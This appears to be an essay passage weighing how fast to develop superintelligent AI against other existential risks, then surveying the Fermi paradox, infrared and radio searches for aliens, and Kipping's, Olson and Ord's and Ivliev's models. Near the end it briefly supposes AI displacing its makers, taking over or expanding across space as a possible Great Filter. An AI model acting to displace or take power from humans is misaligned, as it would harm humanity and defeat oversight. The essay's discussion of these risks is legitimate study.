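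The objection about underspending also still applies to the 2025 revision, in which technology lowers risk either through technical solutions or by making a planner more willing to spend on safety. The world has no such planner. In an online discussion of Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's later work, a reader called Wei Dai offered a different reason to expect safety. Once people have invented nearly everything possible, no new technology can surprise them, and they can build defences against every known threat. This would end transition risk without a wise planner, but people would first have to survive all the inventions.

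### What a century's delay would cost

Suppose people could build advanced AI now with a probability q₀ of catastrophe, or wait T years and build it with a lower probability q₁. Waiting gives the better chance of survival if

(1 − q₁) × e^(−μT) > 1 − q₀

where μ is the yearly state risk that the new technology would remove. Any risk that would continue after the technology arrived does not count, because people would face it whether they waited or not.

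Humanity's survival so far implies that the chance of natural extinction in the next century is below about 0.7% by the strictest standard. The lowest estimate of this upper limit is about 0.01%, and the true chance could be smaller still. Counting only natural hazards, reducing the AI risk by 0.7 percentage points would therefore justify waiting 100 years, even if AI would abolish every natural hazard, and a much smaller reduction might be enough. Including human-made hazards raises the reduction needed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a figure of 0.1% a year, which comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change and is close to Ord's total for human-made hazards other than AI. At that rate, the risk over a 100-year wait is 9.5%.

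The last column of the table shows how far a century of safety work would have to reduce an AI risk of 10% to justify the wait.

| Yearly state risk that AI would remove | Cost of waiting a century | AI risk must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural, lowest ceiling) | 0.01% | 9.99% |
| 1 in 14,000 (natural, strictest standard) | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
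| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

If the only other risks were natural, almost any progress on AI safety would justify a century's delay. With a human-made risk of 0.1% a year, researchers would have to remove about 95% of the danger from AI to justify the same delay. The case for haste therefore depends on human-made threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered disease, and hardly at all on asteroids or ice ages.

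Delaying the AI transition for less than a century may be better than delaying it for a full century or not at all. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, under a 2021 model by Binder, people should wait until the yearly proportional improvement in the chance of a safe transition has fallen to the yearly state risk. For example, if the AI risk starts at 10% and safety work cuts it by 2% of its current value each year, the chance of a safe transition rises by about 0.22% in the first year, so waiting that year is worthwhile only if the yearly state risk is lower than that.

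| Yearly state risk that AI would remove | Best length of wait | AI risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 370 years | 0.006% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 170 years | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 37 years | 4.8% |

In the last case, waiting 37 years raises the chance of survival from 90% to about 92%, while waiting a century lowers it to 89%. High human-made risk makes long delays dangerous, but it doesn't follow that people should hurry.

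These figures also depend on safe AI removing the whole state risk as soon as it arrives. If it removed only half of a 0.1% annual risk, a century's delay would reduce the chance of survival by 4.9%. Starships would remove almost none of the risk while in transit, so today's human-made dangers may be a reason to develop well-controlled AI sooner but are a weak reason to rush interstellar settlement.

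### Galaxies lost by waiting

People who want humanity to settle as much of the universe as possible have another reason to avoid delay. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom pointed out that stars are burning their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. He estimated that each century of delay in colonising the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, loses the potential for about 10^38 human lives. Most of these would be simulated people living in giant computers.

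Despite the size of this number, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny share of what they offer, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that, for someone who wants to maximise total happiness, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

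The expansion of the universe also carries galaxies out of reach. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion per year. A ship leaving now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year for each year of delay. The reachable volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or 1 in 5.5 billion, which is close to Ord's figure.

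Ord estimates that waiting a century would lose one in every 50 million reachable galaxies. His estimate of natural existential risk over the same century is about 5,000 times as large as that fraction. For anyone who only wants humanity to survive, the lost galaxies don't matter, because one galaxy is enough.

### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper is much more favourable to speed because he considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will soon die without one.

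He assumes that the average person now has 40 years left to live. If nobody aged, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those lives were also twice as good.

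Bostrom then considers a model in which people can delay the launch while safety improves. When the initial risk is low, launching at once is usually best. When it is higher, the best delay is usually a few years, though it can be much longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon removes most of the danger and slow progress means that waiting achieves little.

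Nick Bostrom expects researchers to learn most about the safety of superintelligent AI once they have the actual system to study, so he recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A separate medical breakthrough would justify a longer pause, since fewer people would die waiting. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and the healthy.

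The mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly in *Full speed ahead!*. He finds it strange that Bostrom leaves out future generations after doing so much in earlier work to draw attention to them, and he does not think that promising to study them later excuses the omission. He adds that living people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives, and that many, including himself, want humanity to continue after they die. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent, and thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's people before taking such a risk.

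Barnett (2026) defends the focus on the present in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He supports faster AI mainly because he expects it to bring medical progress and prosperity to billions of people now alive. He observes that hardly anyone outside debates about AI asks for decisions to be justified by their effects over the next few billion years. This is true of most decisions, but decisions about AI are among the few that could end human history.

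The following example uses invented risks to show how different the answers to the two questions can be. Suppose people can launch superintelligence now with a 20% risk of extinction, or wait 50 years and launch it with a 5% risk. During the wait, other human-made hazards carry a risk of 0.1% per year.

| | Launch now | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average years of life left for people now alive | 1,120 | About 410 |
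| Chance that humanity survives the launch | 80% | 90% |

People now alive do much better on average with an immediate launch, because most of them would die during the wait, but humanity as a whole has a better chance if the launch is delayed. The two rows are consistent with each other, so Bostrom's calculation cannot settle whether haste makes human extinction less likely. He leaves the analysis for all possible future generations to later work.

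### A pause that never ends

Permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe, would also eventually end in extinction. If human-made hazards carried an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a stagnant civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years. If it somehow eliminated those hazards and faced only a natural risk of 1 in 870,000 per year, that would rise to about 600,000 years.

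In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner writes that "it is stagnation that is risky". In his model with Trammell, very slow growth can also be fatal. With their example numbers, if growth is no longer exponential, technology must advance faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of lasting, which means growing more than 32-fold whenever the elapsed time doubles.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that people need growing wealth before they will make themselves safer. A society with fixed technology could still dismantle its nuclear weapons or close dangerous laboratories, and it might learn to settle disputes more peacefully. Stagnation might then be fairly safe for a long time, though it would leave humanity with no way to survive the brightening Sun.

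In some economic models, the best policy is to stop technological progress. In Jones's Russian roulette model, if γ is above 1, a planner develops technology up to a certain level and then stops, because further gains in consumption are not worth the added risk of extinction. But the planner discounts the future. At 2% a year, a life 1,000 years from now has about one 500-millionth of the weight of a life today, and the Sun's eventual effect on Earth has practically no weight. Stopping at the level that is best for the next few generations could therefore lead to humanity's eventual extinction.

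A pause avoids this only if it ends. Suppose a century's pause would reduce the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, while natural hazards add almost nothing. The pause raises the chance of a good outcome unless there is more than about a 5% chance that it becomes permanent. That could happen if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, or if the government enforcing the pause became a lasting tyranny. A ban would have to hold for hundreds of millions of years to keep people on Earth until the Sun made it uninhabitable, and no institution has lasted even a hundred-thousandth of that time. The more likely danger is that the people least concerned about safety break the ban after a few decades.

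## What the absence of visible alien settlement suggests

Humans may not be the first to choose between haste, delay and a permanent pause. If older civilisations faced the same choice, their fates would be the closest thing to a record of how it turns out, but nobody has found another civilisation. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this absence and the expectation that a galaxy of more than 100 billion stars would contain many civilisations. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where all the aliens were.

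Distance alone does not explain the absence of visible alien settlement. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) cites Michael Hart's 1975 calculation that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could spread through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old. In 1980 Frank Tipler added self-replicating probes to the argument and concluded that intelligent aliens do not exist.

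The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to become a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) quotes Bostrom's description of it as a "probability barrier". Humanity has already passed this barrier if it is the origin of life or of intelligence, but a later barrier would still lie ahead and might be the technology that spreading requires.

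If one star in a million has produced a technological civilisation, there have been 100,000 in this galaxy. Even a 1 in 20 chance that none of them spread would require each to have had at most about a 1 in 33,000 chance of spreading, and humanity would have little reason to expect better odds. This is why Bostrom has written that he hopes searches for extraterrestrial life find nothing. Even simple life on Mars, if it had arisen independently, would suggest that the early steps towards interstellar settlement are easy and that the hard one may lie ahead of us.

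### Searches for heat and radio signals

A civilisation that uses a great deal of energy must get rid of it as heat. If it surrounded its stars with solar collectors, they would absorb visible starlight and emit infrared radiation. Astronomers can therefore look for galaxies that are unusually bright in the infrared, without guessing what the aliens use the energy for.

Wright and colleagues did this in 2015 with WISE, a NASA infrared telescope. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) used later WISE data to look for fainter heat. Also in 2026, Olivia Curtis, Wright and colleagues modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together, using its light at 24 wavelengths. They tested the method by adding simulated collectors to the data. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect collectors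 that took only 4% to 5% of the starlight.

| Search | Galaxies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| James Annis, 1999 | 163 | None uses more than 75% of its starlight |
| Wright and colleagues, 2015 | About 100,000 | None uses more than 85%; 50 could be using more than half, but are probably natural |
| Brian Lacki, 2016 | About 3 million | None is completely enclosed and radiating just above the temperature of empty space |
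| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 19,617 | At most 0.016% turn 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at about room temperature |
| Wright and colleagues, 2026 | 129 | No detections; fewer than 2.6% of galaxies use 25% of their starlight |

The 0.016% figure is less strict than it looks. It rests on about 18,600 galaxies that are too faint in the infrared to host such a civilisation. About 1,000 others in the sample were too bright to rule out. Huang and colleagues had already removed galaxies whose colours suggested an active black hole or a burst of star formation, and a galaxy full of collectors could look much the same. Their result therefore applies mainly to galaxies that already looked ordinary.

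Radio searches have also found nothing. *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (2024) reports no signals from 1,317 galaxies in a search that could detect transmitters with a power of about 10^22 watts or more. That is about 500 million times the world's energy use, although a beam aimed at Earth would need less. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies emits artificial radio waves with a power comparable to that of all its starlight.

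These are searches for enormous energy use, which settlement does not require. If each of a galaxy's 100 billion stars had a settlement that used as much energy as the world does today, their combined heat would be about one six-trillionth of the galaxy's starlight. The best survey could not detect that heat unless it were more than 200 billion times greater. A civilisation that had spread just far enough to outlive its own sun would be invisible from another galaxy.

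### Kipping's intergalactic model

Better evidence may come from the solar system, which nobody seems to have taken over. Hart and Tipler used this to argue that no one in the Milky Way had ever launched an unstoppable wave of probes. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument to other galaxies. His model has three parameters:

- the spawn rate, which is how often a galaxy produces a wave of probes or something similar;
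- the speed at which the wave spreads;
- the earliest time at which a wave could start.

Each wave expands in all directions for ever and makes every galaxy it reaches unable to produce new observers. The share of galaxies taken over by now is

f = 1 − e^(−X)

where X is the average number of waves that would have reached a given galaxy, allowing for the expansion of the universe. X is proportional to the spawn rate and, for the cases below, almost exactly to the cube of the speed, because a wave that travels ten times as fast fills a thousand times the volume.

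Kipping uses two dates for the earliest start. He takes 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang as a reasonable guess, because life on Earth took about that long to produce a technological species. His more cautious date adds 2.8 billion years, the age of the universe when the oldest well-dated rocky planets formed.

| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Share of galaxies that would have to launch a wave to fill half the universe by now |
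|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in 1 million |
| Almost light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in 1 billion |

Humans may live in the empty part of a half-full universe, but the universe is partly full only within a narrow range of spawn rates. It is half full at X = 0.69 and 99.9% full at X = 6.9, so a spawn rate ten times as high leaves almost no empty space. Any rate below that range leaves the universe almost empty.

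Even a nearly full universe would have some gaps, though, and people could only find themselves in one of them. Kipping accepts that this weakens the argument. Under the self-sampling assumption, which holds that people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, living in an empty region is very weak evidence about how full the rest is.

The model also applies only to waves that never stop and leave no room for anyone else. It excludes settlers who left inhabited planets alone and civilisations that stopped after a thousand stars. One reader of the Centauri Dreams article objected that nobody knows whether real materials could survive the journey, or whether probes could keep copying themselves without accumulating errors. If they can't, the universe could be full of civilisations that tried to expand and failed.

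### Why an empty sky may be no surprise

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from false precision. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars formed per year, f_p is the fraction of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each system that has planets. The next three factors are the fractions of those habitable planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most people multiply one best guess for each factor, which treats every guess as certain.

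A toy example shows how using a single best guess for each factor can mislead. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for each gives one star in a billion, or 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If each factor were exactly 0.1, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10^44. But if the factors can vary over their whole range, that chance is 21%, because several of them can easily be small at once.

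The real uncertainty is far larger, because nobody knows how life began. Sandberg and colleagues think the plausible rates at which life arises span at least 200 orders of magnitude. With that range, the average number of civilisations per galaxy is 27 million, but a few very optimistic possibilities account for most of that average, and the median is 0.32. They put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52%, and in the observable universe at 38%, before considering the lack of any visible sign of aliens.

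How much the silence raises these figures depends on what people think they have observed. Hearing nothing from 1,000 stars raises the 52% figure only to 53%, while the 2015 infrared survey raises it from 52% to 66%. If the observation is that nobody has ever permanently settled this part of the galaxy, the figure rises to 99.6%.

The absence of visible aliens mostly lowers estimates of the quantity that was least certain to begin with, the fraction of planets with life. Its median estimate falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by at most about half. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the absence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. That conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the steps humanity has already passed to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of becoming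 detectable were as uncertain as the origin of life.

### The self-indication assumption

Three years later, Ord co-wrote a much gloomier paper, *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021), which examines what follows from the self-indication assumption. Under this assumption, people should reason as if they were a random pick from all *possible* observers, and so favour theories on which more observers like themselves exist.

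Let q be the chance that a civilisation at humanity's stage goes on to expand across the universe. If q is high, expanding civilisations soon take up all the room, and few newcomers can appear. If q is half as large, about twice as many civilisations like ours can arise before the room runs out. The assumption therefore divides the prior probability of each value of q by q itself:

P(q) → P(q)/q

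Someone who was evenly split between a 50% and a 5% chance of success should now be 91% confident in the lower figure. The same adjustment applies separately to every danger that all civilisations must face. Some failures could be harmless, such as deciding to stay at home, but Olson and Ord find no way to limit the extra pessimism to those. Finding no expanding civilisations in a survey does not reduce the pessimism either. Only a successful launch would restore the original estimate, and humanity would no longer need the reassurance by then.

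A simplified example shows where the two papers differ. Suppose life is equally likely to be rare or common, where "common" means a million times as many civilisations at our stage as "rare". Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that something stops every civilisation from spreading.

| Possibility | Before looking | After seeing no one | After also counting observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life is rare, spreading is possible | 49.5% | 98% | 0.01% |
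| Life is rare, nobody can spread | 0.5% | 1% | Negligible |
| Life is common, spreading is possible | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Life is common, nobody can spread | 0.5% | 1% | 99.99% |

If the chance that no civilization can spread between stars starts at 1%, the absence of visible alien settlement alone raises it to 2%. The self-indication assumption raises it to almost 100%, because it gives a million times more weight to a universe with a million times more people in our position. The two calculations use the same observations and the same biology, and differ only in whether they treat our existence as evidence that we live in a crowded universe. The result also depends on prior beliefs about life. Someone who started out 99% sure that life was common would put the chance that no civilization can spread at 50% from the absence of visible settlement alone.

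Critics object that the assumption would make a philosopher nearly certain of any theory with enough observers, before anyone did an experiment. Kipping applies a version of the assumption to his own model and finds that it favours a universe about 63% full, with plenty of civilisations and some space left for them.

Olson and Ord propose testing the argument against the speeds starships can reach. The assumption also favours slow travel, because it divides the probability of each top speed v by v³. Someone who thought practical limits of 10% and 90% of light speed equally likely should become 99.9% confident in the lower one, so fast starships would count against the whole argument. But finding no expanding civilisations partly cancels this prediction. By their formula, a survey that could spot a tenth of the visible civilisations and found none would reduce the 99.9% to 88%. Astronomers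 have already looked at many galaxies, so the test may be much weaker than it first appears.

### AI as the Great Filter

If the filter is ahead of us, AI is an obvious candidate. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) suggests that AI develops much faster than space travel, so civilisations face its dangers while they still live on one planet. Garrett expects them to last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable by radio. With optimistic values for the other factors, the Drake equation puts the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy at 0.01 times that lifetime in years, which gives one or two at any time.

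Short-lived civilisations would fit the silence, but so would long-lived ones if life were rarer. Garrett's values also imply one new civilisation per century, or 50 million in the past five billion years. If AI stopped 99.99% of them, 5,000 would have escaped, and one would be enough to fill the galaxy. To explain the silence, AI would have to stop nearly every civilisation, despite differences in their minds, politics and machines.

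AI is also a less convincing filter if it survives, because an AI that displaced its makers would be better suited to interstellar travel than they were and might have its own reasons to expand. Garrett concedes that such a "post-biological" civilisation could spread throughout the galaxy. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) found that the prevalent intelligence in the universe was much more likely to be artificial than biological in every version of the Drake equation it examined. The absence of visible settlement therefore counts as much against the theory that AI usually takes over and expands as against the theory that biological civilisations usually survive and expand. AI could still be the filter if it started a war that destroyed the machines as well, or if it took over and stayed at home, but neither case involves the hostile, expanding AI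 that would threaten every human settlement.

*Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) offers a happier explanation, that civilisations might be common and long-lived but detectable only briefly. If technology improves by a factor of a million between becoming detectable from afar and becoming unrecognisable, a civilisation whose technology doubles every 25 years is detectable for about 500 years. If AI helps its technology double every year, that falls to about 20 years. This could explain why radio searches fail, but not why no aliens have settled the solar system. Garrett also expects very large structures to remain visible for millions of years.

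### Ivliev's quiet expansion

An AI might also expand without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes a threshold at which AI can run and extend a civilisation's industry beyond its home planet with little help from living beings. Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued that rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire built for prestige. Ivliev agrees, but thinks AI would still want backups.

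His backup is a 10-kilogram probe with archives, genetic information and instructions for building more equipment. At 1% of light speed it would carry 4.5 × 10^13 joules, less than three seconds of world energy supply. Probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, copying themselves only within strict limits and using too little energy for any telescope to notice. Ivliev argues that a backup is worthwhile if

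pV > c

where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation with no backup, V is the value it places on surviving and c is the cost. With c so small, he thinks at least some civilisations would send probes. Since no one has found any here, he infers that probably no old civilisation within reach ever passed the threshold. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, draws out the ominous side: either humanity is among the first to get this far, or the way through is narrow.

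The formula leaves out the chance that the backup works. Freitas's seed factory weighed 443 tonnes, and a 10-kilogram package that could rebuild a civilisation is far beyond anything engineers have designed. A more basic problem is that if the probes are small, dormant and rare, as the theory supposes, the failure to find one is weak evidence that none came, because nobody has searched the Moon and the asteroids for objects that size. Ivliev accepts that probes could be here undetected, but considers it simpler to suppose that none came. He also allows that life or intelligence may be rare, in which case few civilisations reached his threshold, and its dangers are not needed to explain why no probes have been found.

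### What would change the picture

The absence of visible alien settlement is good evidence against the claim that civilisations arise often and at least some of them expand without limit. It does not show which part of that claim is false. More infrared surveys would tighten the limits on how common huge energy use is, but they could not distinguish between life being rare, civilisations dying early, and civilisations settling only modestly.

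Other discoveries would help more. Life that began independently on Mars would show that the origin of life is not extremely hard, though the evolution of intelligence might still be. An old alien probe on the Moon would show that a civilisation had sent a craft between stars. The ruins of an alien civilisation would help even more, since they might reveal what destroyed it.

Even with proof that the filter lies ahead, humanity would not know what to do. The cause could be AI, engineered disease, war or a free decision to stay at home, and the civilisations that failed might have moved too quickly or waited too long.
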